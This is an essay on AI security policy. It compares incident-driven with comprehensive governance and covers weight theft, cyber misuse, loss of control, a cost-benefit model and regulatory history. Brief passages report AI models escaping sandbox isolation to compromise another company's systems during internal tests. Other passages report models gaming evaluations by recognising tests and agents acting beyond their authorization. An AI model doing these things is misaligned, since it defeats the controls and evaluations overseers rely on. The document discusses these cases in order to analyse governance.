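# Incident-driven and comprehensive governance of AI security risks

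## The two approaches and the risks they address

AI security policy consists of the laws, executive orders and voluntary agreements that governments use to try to prevent serious harm from the most capable AI systems. The harm may come from people who steal or misuse a system, or from the system itself when it acts without permission. Governments can respond to each threat as it becomes prominent (incident-driven governance), or assess the range of risks in advance and set up rules and institutions to cover it (comprehensive governance).

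The phrase "AI legislation" obscures this difference and many others. According to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decision-making software and rogue AI. Many of these bills have little to do with security, and those that do depend on a handful of technical terms.

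### Basic terms

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data how to turn inputs, such as a question or a body of code, into outputs. A system is a model plus whatever makes it usable, such as a chat window, content filters and tools. General-purpose models can do many kinds of tasks, and frontier AI means the most capable of them at a given time, together with the systems built on them. Because the frontier moves, a law that defines it by a fixed level of size or skill will soon be out of date. Many frontier systems are now agents. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that use tools and act on their surroundings to pursue goals with little or no human oversight.

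Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Each one sets the strength of a connection in a large network, and training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs very little, and whoever copies them needs only chips to run the model.

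Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that this cannot be undone, whereas a closed model can still be opened later. Users can also remove the safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models catching up with closed ones within a few months, which limits how much time a government gains by keeping a single dangerous model closed.

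Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release, so a rule that takes effect only on release does not cover it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish it from development, because the system is already doing real work, and from release, because outsiders cannot use it. Staff often use versions that comply with any request, and these may also have permissions that no customer's chatbot would get, such as reading private code or launching training runs. Customers, journalists and rivals notice what a released model does but cannot observe an internal one. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned early that commercial and strategic incentives could push more systems into exclusively internal use.

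A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. Testers may give the model a fixed set of problems, try to provoke harmful behaviour, or run an uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who have, say, only the internet. The result can help show whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a measured level of dangerous ability at which stated safeguards or restrictions become due. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, which makes a reassuring result weaker evidence than it used to be.

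US government documents from autumn 2026 use some different names. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, therefore appears there as CAISSI.

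### The main risks

AI security risk means the risk of serious harm from the theft or misuse of frontier AI, or from its unauthorized actions, including loss of human control. The definition leaves out job losses and the effects of AI companions on lonely people, both of which Bengio and colleagues also examine. Those may matter as much, but addressing them requires different agencies and tools.

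Theft comes first because a spy service or criminal group that copies a model's weights can run the model without its developer's restrictions. Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, consider the most advanced American models vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party. They think it could take years just to develop the option of securing some weights against state-level attackers. Sabotage is interference with the model itself, such as planting hidden code during development to gain control of the model later.

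Misuse for cyber attacks has the most evidence. In one competition an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal and state-linked groups were already using such systems when Bengio and colleagues stopped collecting evidence in December 2025. Models have improved a good deal since. *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready* (Bailey, 2026) cites a Mozilla report that its Firefox team, using a model called Mythos, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in the previous 15 months combined. This was a defensive use, but an attacker with the same model could have searched for the same bugs.

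A model could help an untrained person develop chemical or biological weapons by supplying expertise they lack. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule this out. It is still unclear how much of a barrier the need for materials and equipment would be for such a person.

Agents can also exceed their authorization with no malicious user involved. Three US agencies call this a control incident in guidance published on 16 October 2026. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. If an attacker hijacks an agent with planted instructions,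 the agencies treat the agent as instructed, so a hijacking is not in itself a control incident.

A broader definition of "incident" is more useful for judging policy. It covers any event in which an AI system caused harm or acted without authorization, whoever was behind it. A near miss is an event that could have become a harmful incident but didn't, because someone stopped it or it failed by chance.

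Loss of control is the least settled of the risks, and even its definition varies. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and on their evidence the systems of late 2025 lacked the necessary capabilities. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses a lower threshold, requiring only that human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI adequately, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Legislators who use the term in a statute have to choose between these definitions, because an agent that did grave damage for a day before engineers shut it down could count under the second but would not under the first.

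One route to it is AI that automates AI research. If a company's models design the experiments, write the code and launch the training runs for their successors, people check a shrinking share of the work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that developers already use AI internally to automate major parts of safety and oversight. Its priorities therefore include finding out whether the AI systems that supervise other AI are trustworthy.

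### What separates the two approaches

Three differences separate incident-driven from comprehensive governance: what starts the policy, what it covers, and when the government sets its powers.

Incident-driven governance starts from a salient threat, meaning an incident or warning that has gained wide public or political attention. A warning is a disclosure that a dangerous capability, theft or diversion exists or is likely, made before any known harm from it. Policy then deals mainly with the salient threat, and the government takes the powers it needs after the harm or, at best, after the warning. Comprehensive governance starts from an assessment of the range of risks, covers that range, and sets duties, powers and institutions before harm occurs.

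For example, in April 2026 the US developer Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability it judged too dangerous for public release. Officials could respond with rules for hacking or rules for frontier AI.

Rules for hacking might require developers to test new models for cyber skill and give the defenders of important software early access so that they can fix it. Such rules fit the current evidence and can work quickly. The argument for broader rules on frontier AI is that other dangerous skills could emerge as hacking did. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, point out that hacking skill emerged from training models as software engineers, and they expect training for biological research to produce dangerous biological skills similarly. A few weeks' notice may have been enough for software defenders, but vaccines take longer to develop and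 stockpile. Mahmood (2026), in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, also considers it a mistake to focus on cyber capabilities alone, and Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, treat Mythos as one signal in a longer trend.

The two approaches are ends of a scale, and a policy can sit at a different point on each of the three differences between them. For example, the White House issued Executive Order 14409 after the Mythos warning. FAS's *Strengthening EO 14409’s Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment* describes the order's classified government framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models, within a broadly voluntary approach. The order is incident-driven in two respects, because a warning prompted it and it covers one threat. But it also provides for finding dangerous models before they do damage, which a purely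 reactive policy would not do.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) is near the comprehensive end of the range. It proposes that federal agencies publish a common scale of hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber attack and loss of control, and would be modeled on how the Department of Energy categorizes nuclear hazards.

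Many serious positions fall between the two approaches. CSET's researchers consider a range of risks and want action before harm occurs. They favour sharing intelligence with companies, promoting transparency and developing best practices, which mostly require no new powers, while comprehensive legislation remains perhaps years away. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends adopting safeguards that already have consensus now and adding stronger ones as experience accumulates. OpenAI would be subject to such rules, so its preference for consensus warrants some caution. It had also just learned from an incident in which its own models, during internal tests, got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

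### Passing a law and designing it

How a law wins votes is separate from what it contains. In May 2026, K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) described comprehensive AI legislation as unlikely in the near term and Congress as leaning towards narrow bills on discrete risks. By September, LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reported proposals from both parties after high-profile cyber incidents raised concern that developers were losing control of their models. The incidents had increased interest in legislation but had not settled what it should contain.

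In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the newsletter writer gabsherm argues that a crisis gets sweeping legislation through Congress quickly, but that proposals people had already written, and the relationships and trust they had built, usually determine almost all of its content. This is a generalization about Congress and may have exceptions. But if it holds even roughly, a comprehensive law could pass within weeks of a disaster, provided that someone had drafted it beforehand. The law would still count as comprehensive because its design started from an assessment of the risks, and the disaster only provided the votes to pass it. A rough check is whether the text would look much the same had a different incident come first.

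Seeking enough votes to pass a bill can also weaken it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin explains that after the November 2026 elections, a bill would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, then 67 there and 290 in the House to override a presidential veto. He fears that winning over that many members would mean weakening a standalone bill until it was not especially useful. He is more hopeful about separate measures, such as requiring companies to secure their model weights. A comprehensive framework might therefore become law in pieces, and its drafters would need to keep a full list of its measures to know which were still missing.

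### Five questions for judging a policy

It is easy to give a policy a label like "comprehensive." Asking a fixed set of questions about each policy makes it harder to use such labels to conceal gaps, and lets a reader compare an executive order with a bill or a company's promise.

1. Which risks does it cover? The answer lies in the duties a policy imposes, whatever its title or preamble. A duty to test for hacking skill does nothing to stop a thief from copying the weights.

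2. At which stage of a model's life does it apply? The main stages are training, internal deployment, release and use after release. Kwon and Casper found that one federal bill of 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, directs evaluators to look at loss-of-control scenarios but provides for enforcement only once a developer releases a system externally. For open-weight models, the last chance to prevent misuse comes before publication.

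3. What triggers action? It may be an incident, a date in the calendar, an official's judgment or a capability threshold. A policy may also contain a preset response, an action fixed in advance that follows when a stated threshold or event is reached. Without a trigger that brings information in, Leicht and Phillips-Robins foresee "governance by streetlight", in which officials attend to whatever they happen to learn about and whatever developers manage to conceal stays unregulated.

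4. Who has the power to act? Candidates include the developer, a civilian agency, the security services, a private examiner and the courts. It matters whether they can compel anything. Under a voluntary arrangement, a developer can decline to hand over its model.

5. How is it revised? President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day in office, and Bailey's point about that episode is that orders disappear when power changes hands even though the technical work done under them survives. A statute lasts longer, which is a drawback if its drafters guessed wrong about the technology. The hazard-scale proposal would have agencies test the levels against real incidents, so that even a policy designed in advance has some means of correcting itself.

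## Deciding whether to act before an incident

Policymakers often have to decide whether to act on an AI risk before they have much evidence about it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) calls this the "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report. An early rule may prove useless or unnecessary, but a government that waits for stronger evidence may be too late to prevent the harm.

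Political scientists were arguing about the same choice decades before anyone proposed regulating AI, and much of the current debate descends from theirs.

### The case for responding as threats arise

The Yale economist and political scientist Charles Lindblom defended step-by-step policy in "The Science of Muddling Through" (1959). He thought officials mostly compared a few options that differed a little from current policy, chose one, watched the result and chose again. He thought they were right to work this way instead of settling their objectives, surveying the options and picking the best, as the accepted theory required. Because each step is small, most mistakes are small too, and the next step can correct them.

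Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, used the US federal budget to explain his distrust of full surveys. The budget document ran to 2,000 pages and the committee hearings to many thousands more, so nobody could make all the comparisons a complete review requires. Dividing the work among subcommittees helps, but each develops its own goals and somebody still has to combine their work. Officials who attempt the complete review anyway may make worse decisions than if they had kept to a narrower question. The same could happen to anyone drafting a comprehensive AI law, who has to rely on specialists in both weight theft and vaccines, because those who understand weight theft seldom know much about vaccines.

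Lindblom also thought that an official can reasonably ignore important consequences if somebody else attends to them. In his example, a president plans new highways with defence and congestion in mind and ignores the profits of existing toll roads. The toll-road authorities object when the plan reaches Congress. Nobody will act on some neglected concerns until a decade later, when the damage has become clear. Lindblom accepts that delay, and it may be acceptable for highways. But AI systems could barely hold a conversation ten years before Anthropic announced Mythos, so a ten-year lag in AI policy would span many generations of models.

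His method also has a political advantage, because people can support the same measure for different reasons. One senator may vote for better protection of model weights out of worry about China, and another out of worry about terrorists.

Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that taking risks makes a society safer. He contrasted anticipation, which means preventing harm in advance, with resilience, which means learning from harm and recovering in better shape. *Risk and Safety*, by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, sets out what each requires. To anticipate well, a government must know what harm to expect, how probable it is and which remedy will work without making things worse. To be resilient, a society needs wealth, knowledge and capable organizations that it can apply to any problem, including one nobody predicted. If a government spends money guarding against the wrong danger,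 it can't use that money to deal with the harm that does occur.

Wildavsky and Wildavsky also object that advocates of precaution count the harm a technology might do but not the harm of going without it. A ban on training models with strong hacking skills, for instance, would have deprived Mozilla's Firefox team of the model that helped it fix a record number of security bugs.

In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Short (1990) reviewed Wildavsky's book and found much of this persuasive, but thought he took it too far. Short objected that the people who suffer from an error are often not the ones who gain from the trial, and that societies discover many hazards because governments monitor public health, which is itself a kind of anticipation. He also objected that the backups and competition Wildavsky relied on to contain failures work only when the parts of a system fail independently. This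 last objection is serious for AI because if thousands of companies build their products on the same model, the products share its flaws, and an attacker who finds one can use it against all of them.

Wildavsky, the best-known advocate of trial and error, did not recommend it for every danger. Short reads him as preferring anticipation where officials can predict what is coming and know what to do about it. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagined a society in which the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. They wrote that such a society would need to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover. Someone who accepts Wildavsky's theory therefore still has to ask which AI risks fall under his exceptions.

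Another argument for waiting is that a government can lock in a wrong rule, because statutes are hard to repeal and companies organize themselves around them. For example, many early proposals for regulating frontier AI identified dangerous models by the amount of computation used to train them. Developers then found that using more computation while a model was answering could greatly improve its performance, and the computation needed to build a model of a given ability fell. A law with a fixed training threshold would have missed some of the models it was meant to cover. Bommasani and colleagues still consider thresholds necessary, but they want legislators to provide for changing what is measured as well as the threshold's value.

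Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, applied the resilience tradition to AI in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organizations change their habits slowly. This would give governments time to notice and correct problems. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because a failure by any of those few would endanger everyone. They would rather strengthen defences close to where harm occurs, for example by helping software owners find and fix their own bugs.

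The weak point of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that some dangers do not depend on how quickly the economy adopts AI. A spy service can copy a model's weights before anyone has bought a licence to use it. OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face's systems during internal tests, when no customer was using them. But that incident was not a catastrophe, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that societies will get chances to learn.

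Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for any single licensing body to understand. He also expects both the AI industry and its opponents to pressure such a body, and thinks it would concentrate too much power over a fundamental technology.

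This is a good argument against an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration but a weaker one against comprehensive governance, because a framework can cover many risks and still divide the work among several bodies. Ball thinks leaving the industry alone is unlikely to work. He proposes a national transparency standard for the most serious risks, specialized government testing, and a network of private organizations that check developers' claims about their safeguards.

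Ball also says that Mythos was roughly on trend for a model of its size, and that people had for years forecast that AI would hack at an expert level. If he is right, officials could have predicted at least one major AI risk well in advance, which would meet the first half of Wildavsky's test for anticipation.

### The case for acting first

A government that waits for incidents deals only with the risks that have caused them. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained in "Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation" (1999) why this tends to produce poor choices. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can think of an example. A vivid story therefore makes a risk seem more likely, so people talk about it more, and it then seems more likely still. Some people join in because they take the talk as evidence, while others have doubts but keep quiet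 to protect their reputations. Politicians then respond to how alarmed the public is, which may have little to do with the expected harm.

Some AI risks are much more newsworthy than others. If AI agents break into a well-known company, the incident will be in the news for weeks. Someone who steals a model's weights has good reason to keep the theft secret, so a more dangerous event could get no attention.

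But Kuran and Sunstein's examples included scares over a chemical waste site and an apple pesticide, where they thought public alarm had outrun the evidence. A warning can start a cascade as easily as an accident can. Their remedies, expert review and cost-benefit analysis, support assessing risks independently of current news. Assessors may sometimes conclude that the government should do nothing.

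Jonathan Wiener, a legal scholar at Duke, addressed the opposite problem in "The Tragedy of the Uncommons" (2016), which is too little alarm about catastrophes so rare that nobody alive remembers one. People have no example to bring to mind, and their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of possible deaths. The threat of lawsuits deters little, because after a large enough catastrophe there may be no functioning court and no solvent defendant. Trial and error cannot help either, because people may not survive the first error to learn from it.

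Smaller incidents could fill part of this gap if they resemble the large one closely enough, which has to be judged separately for each risk. Wiener also warns that a drastic precaution can create a catastrophic risk of its own. A government that took over all frontier AI to make it safe would hold extraordinary power, and a later government might abuse it.

In "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell criticized the demand for evidence before regulation. If legislators regulate only what researchers have proved, their laws will share the biases of the research. Developers know the most about their models and choose what to publish. Researchers prefer to study harms that are easy to measure, and there is more data on harms that have already occurred. Tobacco and other industries have also called for more research to delay regulation.

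The three authors separate rules that limit what a developer may do from rules about process, such as duties to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They would demand strong evidence for the first kind and much less for the second, because process rules produce the missing evidence. A sceptic can reply that paperwork is expensive and that companies may learn to fill in forms without finding out anything useful. That is a reason to check what the reports contain, and perhaps to drop a duty that has produced no useful information after a few years.

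Bommasani and colleagues also want to widen what counts as evidence to include simulations, comparisons with earlier technologies and tests in which experts try to make a system misbehave. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that one would do enormous damage. Predictions about how an AI agent will behave next year deserve less confidence, because physicists can calculate the effect of a bomb, whereas Bommasani and colleagues themselves describe current methods of evaluating AI as immature.

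The main historical example is the internet. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program meant to count the machines connected to the network. Within a day it had compromised between 5% and 10% of them, and he could not stop it. Researchers had known about the underlying weaknesses for years, but policymakers had responded to individual incidents without changing the network's design. The courts convicted Morris under a 1986 computer crime law, but the weaknesses remained. By the time the network became commercial, its insecure design was too well established to replace.

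So a government can make a lasting mistake by leaving a technology alone as well as by regulating it. The internet example doesn't prove that early security rules would have done more good than harm, because the internet also brought enormous benefits under light regulation, and nobody can know how it would have grown with strict rules from the start. Ball agrees with opponents of AI regulation that light regulation was one reason for America's success in software.

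### Positions in between

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed a compromise in "Mixed-Scanning" (1967). He compared his approach to watching the weather with two cameras. One covers the whole sky in little detail, and the other examines the areas where the first shows something unusual. Officials would likewise review the whole field periodically and in broad terms, use those reviews to make the few fundamental decisions, and take small steps in between.

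For AI this could mean a short yearly review of every major risk, followed by detailed work on the two or three that had changed most. Such a review would answer much of Lindblom's objection, because nobody would have to understand everything in depth. It would also help keep officials from studying only the latest incident. But officials would still not learn what developers keep from them. A government with no information about internal deployment would miss a danger there no matter how regularly it held the review.

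The California report focuses on that lack of information. Governor Gavin Newsom requested it in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI safety. Bommasani and colleagues recommend rules that generate evidence. Developers would publish information about their safety practices and tests, outside researchers would get legal protection for examining models, employees could report dangers without retaliation, and a reporting system would collect reports of harms that occur in use. California later passed SB 53, which follows much of this approach.

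Bommasani and colleagues suggest judging new evidence by marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older technology such as a search engine. Under this standard, a frightening demonstration counts for little if the model only repeats information found in a library book, and an undramatic result matters if it shows beginners completing a difficult task they had previously failed.

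However, such rules prevent little harm by themselves. Their value depends on how officials use the information and whether warning signs appear before a risk causes serious damage.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock focus mainly on whether a government could act on a warning sign. They propose that governments prepare to regulate AI without yet imposing strict rules. They assume that AI could transform society within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody yet knows the best way to govern it. Their most important assumption is that capable institutions take a long time to build, so a government that starts recruiting experts only when the danger is obvious will not have them in time.

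They want governments to start work now on powers to gather information, capacity to test models before release, channels for sharing intelligence with allies, and voluntary security standards for model weights. They also want agencies to be able to update legal definitions faster than a legislature can amend a statute, which would reduce the danger of locking in a wrong rule.

Winter and Bullock expect nearly all the cost to fall on taxpayers and only a negligible burden on companies. This seems optimistic for mandatory testing, one of their measures, because a developer that must wait for a test result before releasing a product may lose a good deal of money. They also claim that, given the stakes, virtually anything that improves the odds even marginally will be worth its cost. That follows only if officials can tell which measures improve the odds, and Winter and Bullock start from the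 premise that this is very uncertain.

Reserve powers also pose a political difficulty, because they are useful only if officials are willing to use them. If officials wait for a public outcry, governance is still incident-driven, even if the staff are better trained. Setting the response in advance would avoid this.

Most of these writers would support some basic policies before an incident. Ball wants transparency and testing, Casper and his co-authors want process rules, and Winter and Bullock want both, plus the staff to use them. Even Narayanan and Kapoor favour better monitoring of AI failures. The writers disagree much more about placing binding restrictions on developers before anyone has been harmed, and whether to do so depends on the risk.

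### When governments can learn from incidents

Learning from incidents works under three conditions. The losses must be limited to what society can survive and tolerate. Investigators must be able to find out what happened and why. And the fix must be in place before the same thing happens again. Wildavsky had something like the first condition in mind when he recommended sampling the unknown "in small doses".

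The table applies these conditions to the main AI security risks. The entries are judgments, and new evidence could change several of them.

| Risk | Are losses bounded? | Are causes visible? | Is correction faster than recurrence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | Usually, but less so for shared infrastructure | Usually, after an investigation | Sometimes; owners often install repairs slowly |
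| Theft of model weights | No; nobody can recall the copies | Often not; the thief has reason to hide | Only for models not yet stolen |
| Sabotage of a model | Unknown | Rarely, if the hidden code works as intended | Only once someone finds it |
| Chemical weapons | Usually | Partly; the model's role may leave little trace | Sometimes |
| Biological weapons | No, if the disease spreads between people | Partly; the model's role may leave little trace | No; vaccines take too long |
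| Control incidents | So far | Yes, if the developer keeps records and shares them | Sometimes; a new model may fail in a new way |
| Loss of control | No, under the strict definition | Uncertain | No, under the strict definition |

Cyber attacks come closest to the conditions that suit Lindblom's incremental approach. They are frequent, most do limited damage, and defenders have decades of practice in tracing them, so adjusting policy in small steps after each attack is defensible. This is less defensible where hospitals, banks and power companies all run the same software, because a single weakness could then cause far greater losses than usual.

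Theft of weights falls well short of the conditions. The victim may never find out, and a single success gives the thief the model permanently. It also meets the second half of Wildavsky's test fairly well, because security engineers know many of the measures that make theft harder, even if stopping a determined state could take years of further work. A government that waits for a public case of theft before asking for better security learns very little from the delay.

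The main problem with waiting for an incident involving biological weapons is that the first one would be an epidemic. The evidence on how much a model helps an untrained person is disputed, so an official could reasonably doubt that the danger is near. But officials can learn about the risk much better from uplift studies, which measure that help, than from incidents, and the studies leave time to prepare vaccines.

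Control incidents are the most useful and the hardest to interpret. When an agent exceeds its authorization and does minor damage, engineers can study a real failure and may learn how to prevent a worse one. This depends on the developer noticing the behaviour and telling others about it, and on the next model failing in a similar way. Bengio and colleagues reported that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model that seems fixed after an incident may only have learned to behave well when it is being tested.

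For loss of control, the case for acting before an incident depends on how the term is defined. Bengio and colleagues use a strict definition, under which there may be no opportunity to correct anything afterwards. Somani and colleagues set a lower threshold, so engineers might regain control after an incident that meets it and learn a great deal.

The remedies for loss of control are also much less certain than those for theft, so a detailed technical rule written today could easily be wrong. This favors building expertise, demanding information and limiting what untested agents can access over a statute that prescribes one training method, partly because officials can relax the access limits later.

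Using AI to automate AI research affects every row of the table. If developers can produce a new generation of models in weeks, they may replace the system that caused an incident before investigators have explained what happened. That would make the third condition harder to satisfy, even for risks that satisfy it now.

### Weighing the cost of an early rule

A simple calculation can show what the disagreement about timing depends on. The figures that follow are illustrative and estimate nothing about real AI risks. Acting early is worthwhile if

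P × a × L > cT + w

P is the chance of a serious incident within T years, L is the loss it would cause, and a is the share of that loss that early action averts. This share should count only what early action adds, because a government that waits can still limit some of the damage after an incident. The terms that count against acting early are c, the yearly cost of the rule, and w, the expected loss from getting the rule wrong, including the benefits people lose if it holds back useful products.

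Suppose that P is 5%, a is 0.4, T is three years, c is $0.2 billion and w is $0.5 billion. Acting early then costs $0.6 billion over the three years plus $0.5 billion for possible error, or $1.1 billion in total. If the incident would cause a loss of $100 billion, the expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.4 × $100 billion, or $2 billion, so the government should act. If the loss would be $5 billion, the expected benefit is only $0.1 billion, so it should wait. The expected benefit equals the cost when the loss is $55 billion.

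An official who doesn't know P can instead calculate how high it must be for early action to be worthwhile. This partly answers the objection, which people who share the doubts of Narayanan and Kapoor will raise, that nobody knows P for an unprecedented event. With a loss of $100 billion, early action is worthwhile if P is above 2.75%, so the official only has to judge whether the chance is higher or lower than that. If the expected cost of a wrong rule doubles to $1 billion, the threshold rises to 4%. People who disagree about early action can at least use this method to find out whether they disagree about the danger or about the competence of regulators.

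Rules that generate evidence can be worth having even when strict rules are not. Suppose officials in the same example consider the two loss figures equally likely. The average benefit of the strict rule is then $1.05 billion, slightly less than its cost of $1.1 billion, so they would not adopt it. Now suppose a reporting requirement would reveal the true figure before any incident occurred. Officials could then adopt the strict rule only if the higher figure were correct, in which case its benefit would exceed its cost by $0.9 billion. Since this has a 50% chance, the information is worth up to $0.45 billion. Real reports would be worth less because they would be less reliable and might come too late.

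The calculation is a poor guide to the worst outcomes. A loss from which nobody recovers has no sensible price, and multiplying a guess at the price by a guess at the probability produces a number that means little. Wildavsky and Weiner's principle of anticipating what society could not recover from is more useful for such outcomes, though it doesn't settle which precaution to take.

The example so far has involved a single risk, but a government faces several, and the chance that at least one of them causes an incident is higher than it may seem from each risk alone. Suppose there are five independent risks, each with a 10% chance per year of causing a first incident. The chance that any given risk causes no incident in three years is 0.9³, or about 73%. The chance that none of the five does is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%, so the chance of at least one incident in that time is about 79%.

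Suppose one of the five risks then causes an incident, and the legislature passes a law against that risk alone. Even if the law works perfectly, there is a 72% chance that at least one of the other four will cause its first incident in the following three years.

Real AI risks are not independent, because a stolen model can be used for cyber attacks and one flawed training method can affect many systems. If the risks tend to occur together, the chance of at least one incident is lower than 79%, but the chance of several at once is higher. An agency might then have to deal with a theft while it is still investigating a break-in.

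Even when some incident is very likely, a broad framework is justified only if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. Suppose five risks each have a 5% chance over three years of causing a $20 billion loss, and early action again averts 40% of it. Acting early against one risk has an expected benefit of $0.4 billion, so a separate rule costing $1.1 billion would not be worthwhile for any of them. Acting against all five has an expected benefit of $2 billion, so a single framework is worthwhile if it costs less than that in total. This is possible if the same testers, secure facilities and reporting channels can serve several risks. But if Ball is right that one body would struggle with so broad a range, the expected cost of error grows with each added risk and could cancel the savings from sharing resources.

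## What other industries show about rules written after accidents

Calculations like these assume that a government can learn the right lesson from an incident and act on it. The long record of accidents in older industries offers a way to check that assumption.

### How accidents change policy

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that draws officials' attention to a problem. In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events. He defined a potential focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that harms an identifiable place or group, or at least signals possible harm to one, and that officials and the public learn of at almost the same time. He called it "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will attract.

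A theft of model weights may stay secret and so never produce such an event, and a developer may know of a control incident for weeks before anyone else does. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) found that even COVID-19 did not fit the definition, because experts had expected a pandemic and it spread over months. Problems that build up slowly usually get attention through statistics such as case counts, which somebody has to collect.

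Many events that fit the definition change little. According to research that DeLeo and colleagues cite, openings for reform rarely follow a single disaster and usually come after several. An opening is more likely when the harm is severe or when most people accept the same explanation of the cause, which narrows the choice of remedies. It lasts only while the public and the media pay attention. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings get enormous attention but seldom lead to new policy, partly because opposing groups compete to define the problem.

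A law passed after a disaster does not prove that anyone learned from it, and many such laws only give more money to existing programmes. Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, describes a worse outcome after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The attacks exposed failures of intelligence and border control, but emergency services in New York and at the Pentagon coped reasonably well. Congress nevertheless moved FEMA, the federal disaster agency, into the new Department of Homeland Security and took away its preparedness work. Attention shifted to terrorism, and efforts to limit damage from floods and storms declined. Congress returned the preparedness work to FEMA after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. FEMA was already declining before the attacks, and Birkland accepts that Katrina might have overwhelmed any agency, so the reorganization explains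 only part of the failed response to Katrina.

Official inquiries can be equally unhelpful. Birkland (2009) argues in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* that many "lessons learned" reports have little to do with the real causes of a disaster, and that officials produce them to show that they have done something.

In *Policy Shock*, the most systematic comparison of government responses, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues examined oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in several countries. The responses ranged from cosmetic measures that hid inaction to tighter standards and reorganized institutions. In an earlier presentation, *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, Balleisen (2014) listed factors that separate significant change from cosmetic change, including how much work the government had already put into reforms that opponents had blocked, how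 closely people identify with the victims, and whether several crises follow one another. He also noted that the process often takes a decade or more.

The book cannot show how often accidents lead to reform, because its editors chose cases in which some change had followed. The five cases below have the same limitation, since they are well known partly because governments acted. In the book's concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) also point to a major change that no crisis preceded, the 1990 US acid rain programme.

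### Drug law after the 1937 poisonings

By 1937 Congress had spent four years on a bill to replace the weak Food and Drugs Act of 1906. That autumn the Massengill Company sold sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections, dissolved in a poisonous solvent. The law did not require safety tests, and the company had checked only the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medical history *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995) puts the number of deaths at 105.

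The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the recall and recovered most of the 240 gallons. Its only legal ground for seizing the product was the label, which called it an "elixir". That word implied that the product contained alcohol, but it contained none. Ballentine (1981) explains in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the FDA could not have seized the product if the label had read "solution".

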